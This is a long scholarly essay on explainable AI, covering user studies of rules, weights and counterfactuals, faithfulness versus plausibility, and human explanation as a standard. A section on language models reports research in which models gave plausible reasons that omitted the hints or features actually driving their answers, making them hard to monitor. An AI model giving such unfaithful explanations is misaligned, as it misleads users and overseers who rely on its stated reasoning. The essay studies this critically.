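The evidence for causal structure comes from the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Madumal and colleagues had 120 people watch agents play and then predict what the agents would do. People given explanations based on a causal graph predicted better than people given either of two simpler kinds. The causal explanations connected an action to its later effects, unlike the rules in the insulin study. That may be why they helped with prediction when the insulin rules did not, but this is only a guess because the studies differ in so many other ways.

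### How people reason with rules and weights

Studies of simpler explanations also often conflict. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) reviewed earlier comparisons between rules, such as those in a decision tree, and weights, such as those in the bank's formula. In one comparison, people predicted a model more precisely and with less effort when they were given rules. In a broader one, people predicted a model better with weights from LIME. A third, with many participants, favoured decision trees over a linear model.

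To find out why, Bin Rawshan and colleagues first asked 24 students to think aloud while they used both formats. The students had to predict a model's decision, then change one input to reverse it. The researchers identified seven strategies, which the loan example can illustrate:

- **Rough calculation:** Multiply the largest weights by the applicant's values, add up the results and ignore the rest.
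- **General impression:** Remember that debt counts heavily against an applicant and see whether hers looks high, without using the numbers.
- **Following the tree:** Compare her values with one threshold after another until a branch ends in a decision.
- **Working backwards from the weights:** Note that she is 0.4 points short, pick the largest weight, which is 0.5 for debt, and divide. The answer is 0.8, or 8,000 euros less debt.
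- **Working backwards from an impression:** Lower her debt until the application feels good enough.
- **Crossing a threshold:** Move one value to the other side of a threshold in the tree, usually the first or the last. The researchers count these as two strategies in the interviews but combine them in their model.
- **Repeating an earlier change:** Raise her income because that worked for the previous applicant.

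The main study tested 340 people on two datasets, one on wine chemistry and one on mushroom features. Some participants saw rules, some weights, and some a mixture. In half the tests, the researchers hid the explanation, so participants had to work from memory. The table shows the clearest differences in the share of correct answers.

| Task | Data | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the decision with the explanation on screen | Mushrooms | 79% | 66% |
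| Predict the decision from memory | Wine | 64% | 72% |
| Change one value to reverse the decision | Wine | 27% | 44% |

Rules worked well for the mushrooms, where the features combine in less regular ways and the tree was slightly smaller. Weights worked well for the wines, where the relationships are closer to linear. Rules were also harder to remember. When they disappeared from the screen, accuracy fell from 79% to 64% for mushrooms and from 75% to 64% for wines, while people who had seen weights did about as well from memory as with the weights on screen. The better form of explanation therefore depended on the data and on whether people could still see the explanation, so a study that tested only one combination could not show which form is better in general.

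Bin Rawshan and colleagues then built CoXAM, a computer model of a person using these explanations. It chooses the strategy with the highest value, calculated as

value = chance of a correct answer − γ × expected time

where γ is how much the person minds spending time. On the wine data, following the tree took the simulated user 9.1 seconds and using a general impression of the weights took 11.1. Suppose the chances of a correct answer are 70% and 71%, and γ is 0.01 per second. The values are then 0.609 for the tree and 0.599 for the weights, so the user picks the slightly less accurate strategy because it is faster. A more informative explanation can therefore fail to help if using it takes too long.

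CoXAM's accuracy correlated strongly with the participants' across 12 combinations of data, format and test when the task was to predict decisions (0.91), and less strongly when the task was to reverse them (0.72). The researchers had fitted CoXAM to the same participants, so this is weaker evidence than if it had correctly predicted the accuracy of new people.

Most people could not work out from rules or weights how to reverse a decision. This supports one argument for counterfactual explanations, that it may be better to tell people a change that would work. Part of the difficulty came from the explanations, which only approximated the model and agreed with it in just 90% of the test cases. The participants were also a selected group, because another 300 people failed a comprehension check and did not take part.

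### People who ignore the explanation

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a companion study, applied the same approach to feature attribution. In it, 335 people predicted a model's decisions about wines, forests or incomes from five features. One group saw attributions as bars pointing towards one decision or the other. A second saw only the features that supported the decision, with the strength of each but not its direction. A third saw no explanation.

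People who had practised with either kind of explanation predicted decisions better than the third group even after the explanation was removed, so they had learned something about the model. While the explanation was on screen, people predicted slightly better with full attributions than with the reduced version, and significantly better than with no explanation. This advantage is weaker evidence of understanding, because anyone could work out the decision by adding up the bars. The exact pattern varied across the three datasets.

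The reduced version resembles the selective explanations people give one another. For an applicant with a high income and a very high debt, it would show the debt and omit the income. But leaving information out made people's reasoning less consistent. To infer how they reasoned, Bin Rawshan and colleagues matched each person's answers to strategies that 20 students had described in interviews. Everyone who saw full attributions appeared to add up the bars. Among those who saw the reduced version, 37% to 39% tried to do something similar by guessing each direction, and 22% to 35% appeared to ignore the explanation and look only at the features. A few treated the bars as if they were facts about the case.

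One student in the interviews had stopped using the reduced explanations because predictions based on them were sometimes wrong. If a third of a group ignores an explanation, the average score can make the explanation look weak even though it helps everyone who uses it. A different group or a short tutorial could change the result.

The researchers inferred the strategies from people's answers, and the evidence for them is mixed. CoAX, the computer model built from these strategies, fit people's answers more closely than three standard machine learning models did. But on a measure that penalises extra parameters, two of those models did better than CoAX for people who saw full attributions, although the paper highlights CoAX as the best fit. The researchers also used CoAX to simulate experiments they had not run, for example with more features, and recommend treating the results only as hypotheses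 to test on people.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Several of these experiments measured both what people thought of an explanation and what they could do with it.

| Comparison | What people reported | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or no explanation (van der Waa and colleagues) | They understood the system better with rules | Named the deciding factor better, but predicted advice no better |
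| Counterfactual or causal (Warren, Byrne and Keane) | They were more satisfied with counterfactuals and trusted the system more | Predicted decisions equally well |
| Counterfactual or causal (Celar and Byrne, first experiment) | They found counterfactuals more helpful | Predicted decisions equally well |
| Nearest or realistic counterfactual (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer) | No difference | Learned more from the nearest |

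In three of the four comparisons, opinions improved but predictions did not. The game about imaginary animals had the opposite result, so satisfaction and trust don't always rise more easily than performance. In the second insulin experiment, explanations also did not significantly raise people's confidence that they could tell good advice from bad (p = 0.07). The studies are better evidence that opinions and performance can change independently, so researchers can't infer one from the other.

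The difference between liking an explanation and learning from it matters most when an organisation benefits from being trusted. Warren and colleagues worried that people could come to trust a system they don't understand because they like its explanations, even if they learn little from them. A bank that chose between "if" and "because" explanations by counting complaints might pick the wording that applicants found more satisfying, even if it didn't help them understand the bank's decisions any better.

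Few of the experiments isolate the principle they are meant to test. Celar and Byrne came closest, with explanations that differed only in wording. Buçinca and colleagues also had a suitable comparison, because they included random foils. The insulin study compared contrastive explanations with each other and with no explanation, so any benefit could have come from the extra information rather than the contrast. The researchers asked participants to rate each version's readability and layout, to check that neither had an unfair advantage, but did not test the ratings statistically.

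Studies of AI explanations in general give little reason to expect large benefits. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that people made better decisions with AI predictions and explanations than they did alone, but that adding explanations to the predictions had no detectable effect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in several large experiments that explanations failed to help and could even make it harder for people to notice a model's mistakes.

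## Can an explanation be selective like a human one and still faithful to the model?

A bank that picks the wording its applicants like best is choosing an explanation for its effect on them. Miller allowed for this in his review. He found that people judge explanations by their simplicity, generality and coherence, as well as by how likely they are to be true. He wrote that if an AI system is supposed to report the most likely causes, these three qualities can help it choose among them. But if the aim is to create trust, they may count "beside or even above likelihood", because people may trust a system more when it gives a simple explanation they accept than when it gives a more likely one.

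This advice suits an explainer who has to infer the cause, such as a mechanic listening to an engine. The bank has nothing to infer, because its formula determines the decision. If the bank preferred a convincing explanation to a likely one, it would be telling the applicant something it knew to be false. That would break Grice's maxim of quality, which Miller's review also includes in its account of good explanation.

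### Explanations that persuade

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that accuracy to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations. By this definition, even shortening an explanation to make it easier to follow is persuasion, so persuasion need not be dishonest.

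Herman worried about testing explanations on people. Users understand and trust a model better when it matches their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation can score higher by being wrong in the same way. Researchers then publish and imitate the methods with the best scores, so the field could drift away from accuracy without anyone intending it.

One of Herman's proposals was to make the influence of the user's expectations explicit. The software would include this term in the quantity it tries to make as small as possible:

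C × (output the user expects − output the explanation implies)²

C runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far users trust their own judgement over the explanation. Suppose the loan applicant expected a score of 0.4, while the bank's model gave her −0.4. If the software also minimises the squared distance from the model's score, the explanation will imply a score of (−0.4 + 0.4 × C) ÷ (1 + C). This equals the model's score when C is 0 but rises to 0, which is enough for a loan, when C is 1, so an explanation fitted to a very confident applicant would imply that the bank had approved her. The formula at least shows how much accuracy the designer has given up, but Herman notes that finding out what users believe is expensive and never complete.

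Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" here, because the judge will act on it and has no reason to doubt it.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, by the same two researchers, goes further and calls pursuing plausibility an ethical issue. People who ask for an explanation of an AI system want to understand its decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. When the model is wrong, a convincing explanation turns an innocent mistake into something like a lie. Developers who reward a program for convincing people are responsible for the result, even though the program doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

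### Omission, misleading omission and invention

The bank's explanation could be called unfaithful because it leaves out true causes, because what it leaves out misleads the applicant, or because it cites a factor the model never used. Her income, debt and years of employment each contributed to the refusal, so the bank can truthfully name any one of them.

| | What the bank tells her | True of the formula? | What she might do | New score |
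|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Your debt was too high. With 12,000 euros or less, we would have granted the loan." | Yes | Pay off 8,000 euros | 0 (granted) |
| Misleading omission | "Your debt was too high." | Yes | Pay off 5,000 euros | −0.15 (refused) |
| Invention | "You have too many credit cards." | No | Cancel two cards | −0.4 (refused) |

The misleading omission may harm her more than the invention, although only the invention is false. She thought any reduction in her debt would be enough, so she paid off 5,000 euros and was refused again. She might also assume that her income was fine because nobody mentioned it. If she then agreed to shorter hours and earned 25,000 euros, even paying off 8,000 euros of debt would leave her score at −0.2. A check that looks only for false statements would miss the misleading omission.

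An explanation can mislead by omission even when nobody intended it to. In some text classifiers, one component selects words and a second classifies the text from those words alone, so the selected words appear to be the whole basis for the decision. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations* gives the example of a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. Suppose the first component has learned that "Iran" often appears in negative reviews, but its developers have also trained it to select words that people would give as reasons, and people avoid giving "Iran" as one. It therefore selects "disappointed", and the second component classifies the review as negative. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the classification positive, but a user who sees only "disappointed" would not suspect this.

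The example is fictional, but the researchers also tested whether selected words carry hidden information. They gave another program only the positions of the selected words in film reviews and had it predict the classifier's decisions. It was right 69% of the time for one method and 54% for another, where chance would be 50%. Reading the highlighted words therefore can't rule out that the classifiers used the positions, though the test doesn't prove that they did.

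### Must a post-hoc explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that any post-hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, the person who receives it can't tell whether her case is among the other 10%.

This is a strong argument against an approximation of the whole model, but it doesn't apply to every statement about a single decision. "With a debt of 12,000 euros, we would have granted the loan" is incomplete but exactly true. The bank could confirm it by running the altered application, even if its model were a network with millions of parameters. An explanation can therefore be selective and still faithful.

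Rudin also objects that an explanation can include factors the model never used. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Since both are correlated with race in the data, an explanation such as "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could reproduce most of the predictions of a model that doesn't use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, the secret risk tool used in US courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that its own model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions", since they describe patterns in the outputs and may not show how the model produced them.

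### Why agreement with people is a poor test

Researchers often evaluate explanations by comparing them with human judgement, such as by checking whether a method highlights the same words as people do. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that proposed ways to evaluate explanations without new experiments on people. It sorted these into 41 groups, of which 12 measure plausibility and 18 directly measure faithfulness. The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with a supposedly correct answer, which may be people's annotations or a pattern built into artificial data.

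Human annotations show how a person would have decided, but the model may have decided differently. When the model's reasoning is strange, a method that hid it behind a sensible-looking picture would score better against the annotations than one that revealed it, even though this is when users most need a warning. User ratings of the wolf classifier's explanations have the same problem.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, showed how badly such a score can fail. They used a simple linear model that recognises handwritten digits and whose attributions can be read directly from its weights. The Pointing Game tests whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies on the digit, and the model scored 100%. Wang and Wang then changed the weights so that the top left pixel added the same large amount to the score of every digit. The model's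 classifications stayed the same, with an accuracy of 79.51%, and the attributions were still correct, but its Pointing Game score fell to 0%.

The corner pixel is a slightly odd example because it doesn't affect which digit the model chooses. A contrastive explanation of why the model chose "7" rather than "1" would subtract one score from the other, and the corner's contribution would cancel out. The test's result, that the corner doesn't help to explain the classification, was therefore correct, but it was based on where the digit was rather than on how the model worked.

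Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They took an untrained image classifier, whose internal numbers were random, and altered photographs imperceptibly until it labelled them correctly. Its accuracy rose from 0.1% to almost 100%, compared with 72% for a trained version on ordinary photographs. The untrained classifier's heat maps looked far less sensible than the trained one's. Faithful heat maps should look strange here, because the classifier was responding to invisible changes and had never learned what a dog looks like.

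Someone who sees a strange explanation can't tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not judge faithfulness at all, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also warn against judging faithfulness by how well people perform a task with the explanations. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although every explanation was false. Task-based user studies of the kind Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend can therefore show that an explanation is useful, but not that it is faithful.

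Tests without people also have problems. A common test hides the pixels with the highest attributions first and measures how quickly the model's accuracy falls. When Wang and Wang ran this test on an image classifier, accuracy fell faster when they hid pixels in random order than when they followed Grad-CAM's heat map. They don't believe that random maps are better explanations. The scattered gaps may have disrupted the image more than a single hidden patch did.

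Jacovi and Goldberg expect researchers to find a counterexample to every explanation method, because every explanation loses information. They therefore propose measuring degrees of faithfulness, so that researchers can say for which models, tasks or inputs a method is faithful enough to be useful.

### Choosing only among real causes

A faithful explanation does not inform people who cannot follow it. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, give the example of a student who asks a language model what 5! is. The model may have memorised the answer, but telling the student so would not help her learn. She needs to see that 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120.

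The example is a weaker defence of unfaithful explanations than it seems. The student asked about factorials and got an answer that is true of factorials. It would mislead her only if she took it as an account of how the model found the number. The loan applicant, however, is asking about the bank's decision, so a plausible story that isn't true of the model would not answer her question.

By Miller's account, Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether the explanation was correct) and completeness (whether it included all the causes). Explanations that were both sound and complete gave people the best understanding but took the most effort relative to their benefit. Complete but less sound explanations improved understanding more than sound but incomplete ones did, though they reduced trust. People liked the sound but incomplete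 explanations least and asked for more clarification. Those explanations are the closest to the short, true ones that people give one another, so a designer can't assume that users will be satisfied with one correct cause. However, the participants were learning how a recommender worked, which takes more information than understanding a single decision.

Kulesza and colleagues advised designers to make explanations sound and complete without overwhelming the user. Completeness conflicts with that last aim, but soundness need not. In 2017, Herman proposed that a system first establish what influenced the model and only then decide how much of it to tell the user. The first step produces the most accurate explanation that the format allows, such as a decision tree with 40 levels. The second adapts it to the user, for example by cutting everything below the tenth level. The shortened tree needs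 its own check against the model, because removing branches can change its predictions.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations* builds a check into the method. The model first makes its decision from the whole text. Another component then selects words that support the decision, and the software confirms that the model makes the same decision from those words alone. The method presents the selected words only as evidence for the decision, not as everything that influenced it. In the loan example, the software would list the three real causes, choose debt because it is the most unusual, and confirm that a debt of 12,000 euros would have led to approval.

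This order prevents invented reasons but not misleading omissions. The word "disappointed" might be enough on its own for a negative classification, so an explanation that cited only that word would pass the check and leave out "Iran". The designer therefore also needs a rule about what the explanation may not omit. Such a rule could require the bank to state the threshold and mention that other changes would also have been enough.

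The criteria people use to select causes can also produce false explanations unless the software applies them only to features the model used. Miller praises preliminary work by Bekele and colleagues on a program that decides whether two photographs show the same person. The program explains a match by features such as clothing or a backpack, and a mismatch by features such as age or hair colour, because the researchers expected people to accept such explanations more readily. If it had matched two photographs by the person's hair, an explanation that cited the backpack would be false.

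Rudin would avoid the problem by using a model that people can read. She reports that three simple rules based on age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposal to bar organisations from using black boxes for high-stakes decisions unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg caution against accepting that a model is "inherently interpretable" until someone has tested the claim. People who can read a model can easily spot an invented reason, but an explanation of the model can still mislead by leaving reasons out. For example, the bank's formula is very simple, but "your debt was too high" still misleads the applicant.

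### Do language models give their real reasons?

Language models can generate convincing reasons whether or not those reasons influenced their output. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this partly to training on people's ratings, which reward answers that sound coherent. In one of their hypothetical cases, a model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy, and its explanation lists the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level, but the prediction depends on how long ago the patient last saw a doctor. A physician would probably accept the explanation because it sounds medical.

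Agarwal and colleagues describe two early tests from 2023. Turpin and colleagues showed models a few solved multiple-choice questions, with options reordered so that the correct answer always came first. On new questions, the models shifted towards the first option even when it was wrong, and wrote explanations that justified it without mentioning the pattern. Lanham and colleagues studied chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. They cut this text short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model probably hadn't needed the text to reach its answer. That alone doesn't make the text false. The bank's list of attributions, for example, is accurate even though the software produces it after the decision.

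*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates three properties that such tests can measure. The written reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it includes everything in the question that affected the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. If a model follows a misleading hint without mentioning it, its reasoning is incomplete and misleads by omission, even though every sentence in it may be true.

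Newer models also often leave out such hints. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), these models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. The paper also summarises research that found reasoning models more faithful than ordinary ones, but far from perfect. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study by Young in which the faithfulness of 12 models with freely available weights ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did.

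These figures differ widely, which is a reason not to quote any one of them as the faithfulness of language models in general. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that earlier experiments showed faithfulness to depend on the combination of model, task and type of reasoning. It also describes research in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors.

### Predicting a model from its own explanations

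Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that tests with misleading hints catch only models that follow the hints. Models make this mistake less often as they improve, so the tests reveal less. Mayne and colleagues instead asked whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what it will do in a similar case. This test can detect misleading omissions as well as inventions. For example, an applicant told only "your debt was too high" may wrongly predict that lowering it to 15,000 euros would be enough.

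They gave 18 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. Each question had a partner that differed in no more than two features, and there were 7,000 such pairs. Five other language models predicted the answer to the partner question, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation had delivered:

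gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, for example, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.30, or 20%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Prediction accuracy rose for every model, by about 4 to 11 percentage points.

Mayne and colleagues also compared each model's explanations with those that other models gave for the same answer. The model's own explanations were more helpful, even when the other models were stronger. This is good evidence that the explanations contain some information about the model that other models lack, because if they were only plausible stories, a stronger model's explanations should have been at least as helpful.

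Some explanations still led all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for larger ones, including GPT-5.2 (7.7%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (6.4%). In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, contradicting that principle. The researchers collected only one answer per question, so some reversals may be random, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

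Unlike this example, the wider results mostly don't suggest that models hide socially sensitive reasons. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead if the person's education changed between the two questions. A change of sex, race or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly have difficulty describing how they use the most relevant features.

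The experiment is a limited test of faithfulness. The predictors were language models, so people might benefit more or less from the same explanations. An explanation can also predict behaviour without describing its cause, as the rule about race does for models that use only age and criminal history. Pairs that differ in one or two features reduce this risk, because a rule based on race would fail whenever race changed but the real causes did not.

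### How well do people know their own reasons?

People's explanations of their own behaviour have similar faults. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence in a 1977 article, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. When the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

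Turpin and colleagues found something very similar in their models, which also favoured an option because of its position and gave other reasons. Position may have influenced the shoppers indirectly. If they examined the stockings from left to right and tended to favour the last pair, "I liked the feel of these" was perhaps incomplete rather than invented. But since the pairs were identical, the feel can't explain why they preferred that one.

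Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often don't observe the causes of their choices and instead report what would plausibly cause such a choice. They supported this with studies in which observers who only read a description of the situation named much the same causes as the participants did. On their view, people's reports are correct mainly when the true cause is also a plausible one.

Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison for a language model and found, unlike Nisbett and Wilson, that its own explanations were better than those of outsiders. This doesn't mean that language models know themselves better than people do, because Nisbett and Wilson studied situations in which they expected people to overlook the real cause, while Mayne and colleagues used ordinary questions whose relevant features were all stated in the text.

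Stated reasons are easier to check in a language model than in a person. A psychologist can't ask a shopper to choose again as if for the first time, with the stockings in a different order, so they have to compare different people. A developer can give a model the same question thousands of times and change one detail at a time. An engineer could check the hospital robot's stated reason in this way by changing only the closure notice.

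## Should human explanation be the standard for AI explanation?

Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave reasons that could not have been the real ones. If people can explain their own choices so badly, it is not obvious that designers should want machines to explain things the way people do. Experiments on human explanation describe what people do, and a further argument is needed to get from there to what a bank's software ought to do. Miller's case can be set out like this:

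1. People expect a machine's explanations to resemble the ones they get from other people.
2. They find explanations that meet this expectation easier to grasp.
3. An explanation that is easier to grasp serves them better.
4. Designers should therefore model AI explanations on human ones.

Miller takes the first premise from de Graaf and Malle. He relies on the second when he argues that people's biases and social expectations "can improve human interactions with explanatory AI". He doesn't state the third, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

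The evidence for the first two premises is mixed. People readily explained a self-driving car's behavior in terms of its goals, but the contrastive explanations in the insulin study did not make participants better at predicting the system's advice.

Miller's claims also vary in strength. He calls human explanation a "useful starting point" and accepts that his findings won't be feasible for every application, but he writes that understanding how people explain things "seems almost essential". Designers can abandon a starting point that tests poorly, but a standard is more demanding because they would judge the results by it.

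### Copying people's mistakes

Some of the habits psychologists found in human explanation are errors, which counts against the third premise. Lombrozo's participants tended to prefer a single disease as an explanation, even when a pair of diseases was more probable. If diagnostic software copied this preference, doctors would find its explanations easy to grasp but would sometimes overlook the second disease.

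Miller and colleagues came close to recommending in 2017 that AI copy human explanation. They proposed simplicity and coherence as criteria for AI explanations, where coherence means consistency with what a person already knows. A program that gave coherence too much weight would struggle to correct a user's false beliefs.

The best reply is that designers can use knowledge of a bias to counteract it. Miller advises them to consider what people could infer from an explanation, "both correctly and incorrectly". If people tend to assume that a refusal had a single cause, the bank can add that a higher income would also have been enough for approval. But software that does this no longer explains exactly as a person would, so the reply supports using psychology to learn about users, not as a template for explanations.

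The objection is also weaker in the bank's case. The bank knows every cause of the refusal, so it can cite the debt alone without choosing a less probable explanation.

An apparent bias can also be expertise. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, cites a study by Coderre and colleagues in which intuition did significantly better than deliberate hypothesis testing for diagnosis in gastroenterology. This is a good reason not to override a specialist's judgement, but it has little bearing on an applicant reading a letter from her bank.

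### Single decisions and general patterns

Miller's review is about everyday explanations of single events and decisions. An auditor may instead want to know how the bank weighs income against debt across all its applicants. At this bank, an applicant needs another 12,500 euros of income to offset every extra 10,000 euros of debt. The auditor would not find this rule stated in a thousand letters that each explained one refusal, but might be able to work it out from them.

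This kind of understanding is closer to what scientists look for. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) describes the philosopher Michael Friedman's view that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent phenomena. The auditor's rule does this on a small scale by replacing many separate decisions with one pattern. The first premise therefore fails for some users, because auditors, developers and scientists don't always expect the kind of answer people give each other in conversation.

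Miller can reply that he never claimed otherwise. He chose everyday explanation because users lose trust when they can't follow particular decisions or behaviour. He and his colleagues also wrote in 2017 that computational problems were interesting in their own right, and they did not ask for every paper to include an experiment on people.

The boundary isn't sharp, however, because an everyday explanation can cite a general pattern. In a dialogue Miller invented, a user asks a program that labels pictures of insects and spiders how it knows that spiders have eight legs. The program answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labeled as spiders.

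Mittelstadt and colleagues define everyday explanation more broadly. They include accounts of how a trained model works in general, because these require only the causal relationships between the model's variables, not scientific laws. By that definition, the auditor's question would call for an everyday explanation. But the experiments about George's fight and the receptionist's pens concerned single events, so they don't show how best to explain a pattern that covers every applicant.

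### Understanding as the goal

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that researchers should aim for understanding and treat explanation as only one way to reach it. He criticizes the traditional scientific explanation, which has to be true and which he thinks nobody can give for a black box. He fully endorses Miller's call to use psychology, but some of his examples suggest that human-style explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

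A subway map distorts distances and the positions of tunnels, but passengers can understand the network from it without an explanation. An orrery, a mechanical model of the planets, can show why a planet sometimes seems to move backwards better than a verbal account does. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls scientific models like these "true enough" for a purpose. Páez adopts her phrase and thinks simplified approximations of AI models can work in the same way. If the bank used a neural network, a loan officer might learn a lot from a chart of how approvals vary with income and debt, even if the chart didn't show the cause of a refusal.

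Páez also describes someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth but can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped. He knows the cause of the warming but doesn't understand it. An applicant who hears only that she would have got the loan with a debt of 12,000 euros is in a similar position. Suppose she expects to earn 35,000 euros next year and owe 16,000. With the same two years of employment, her score would be 1.4 − 0.8 + 0.4 − 1.0 = 0 and the bank would grant the loan, but she can't work this out from what it told her. The explanation was easy to grasp but didn't let her predict the decision in a new case, which is a second problem for the third premise.

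Defenders of the human form can answer that people rarely stop at one sentence. Miller treats explanation as an interaction, and the applicant could ask about 35,000 and 16,000 euros. Walton's examination, in which the explainee has to answer a new question, tests much the same ability that Páez regards as a sign of understanding. Páez would not be fully satisfied, because he thinks people who only try out inputs generalise from a few results without knowing how the model works. That limitation matters to an engineer who has to predict when the model will fail, but much less to an applicant with one plan to check.

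Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that approximations can mislead people who don't know their limits. They describe the problem using the philosopher Mary Hesse's distinction between properties of a model that are known to match the thing it represents, those known not to match, and those whose match is unknown. Páez agrees, and requires approximations to be as faithful as possible, with their limits clearly stated.

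Later philosophers have been more cautious about how much understanding such methods provide. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that post-hoc explanations can give a weak form of "objectual" understanding, meaning understanding of a system as a whole, but not explanatory understanding of the model. It also discusses Emily Sullivan's comparison of neural networks to highly idealised scientific models, which provide "how-possibly" explanations, or accounts of how something could come about. A scientist may find such an account valuable, but the applicant needs to know why the bank actually refused her.

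Psychology is still needed when understanding is the goal, since only experiments can show which approximations people understand. Páez cites a credit-scoring experiment by Huysmans and colleagues in which decision tables worked better than decision trees or rules. The participants were 51 graduate business students, and Páez considers the study of limited use.

### Explaining without shared knowledge

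People can keep explanations short because they share so much knowledge. When someone blames the Challenger disaster on faulty seals, the listener already knows about the oxygen, the fuel and the launch. A model may have none of the knowledge that its users assume it has. In Miller's dialogue, the user asks why the program didn't label the picture as an octopus, since an octopus can have eight legs too. The program replies that it only classifies arthropods, but the user had assumed that it was choosing among all animals.

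This is an objection to the second premise. An explanation may seem easy to understand because the listener has filled its gaps with human knowledge, in which case she has understood something other than the model.

Listeners also judge an explanation by who gives it. Miller describes an experiment by Dodd and Bradshaw in which participants read an account of a vehicle accident from either a neutral bystander or the driver. They later recalled the bystander's false presuppositions as facts, but not the driver's. People who think of software as neutral might accept its hidden assumptions too. Miller expects the opposite problem, that users will discount explanations they see as attempts to win their trust. The experiment involved no machines, so it doesn't show which is more likely.

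People often have to explain things to listeners who lack the background, such as children or patients, and they cope by checking what the listener knows. Miller suggests that an AI system could do the same, and could even consider what the user believes about the system itself. The question about the octopus was useful because it revealed the program's limits in a single exchange.

This remedy works only if the causes of the model's decisions can be described in terms the user understands. The bank's formula uses income, debt and years of employment, which any applicant understands. But the untrained image classifier in Wang and Wang's experiment responded to changes in photographs that nobody could see, and conversation could not turn those changes into the kind of reason people give one another.

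### The case for "Explanatory AI"

All four objections are reasons to follow human explanation less closely, but Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* for following it more closely. They propose "Explanatory AI", which would use systems such as language models to answer "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the model arrive at this output?" In their example, software recommends a change in a patient's medication and displays attributions of +0.12 for age and +0.15 for kidney function. They argue that clinicians need an explanation in terms of medical reasoning, the patient's situation and established care protocols.

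Meske and colleagues propose favoring explanations that are plausible in context over exhaustive detail about the algorithm when this helps people understand. They present this as a complement to existing methods. For instance, a loan officer could keep the attributions for the regulator and give the applicant a narrative.

Researchers interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care, and interviewed six AI experts. The nursing staff preferred explanations that sounded like advice from a colleague, and none of them said they wanted to know how the algorithm worked. But much of what they asked for was help with paperwork or videos on tasks such as applying a bandage, which is weak evidence about what they would want to know if an AI system changed a patient's dose. One AI expert warned that the risk grows as explanations move away from the model, because it becomes harder to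 trace where the information came from.

Meske and colleagues require explanations to be faithful, true and consistent with professional knowledge as well as plausible. They allow a system to omit details but never to give reasons that its source doesn't support. When it explains another model's decision, the factors it presents as decisive must have been decisive. When it works alone, however, "fidelity" means agreement with the documents it draws on, so an explanation could meet the requirement without revealing anything about how a model reached a decision.

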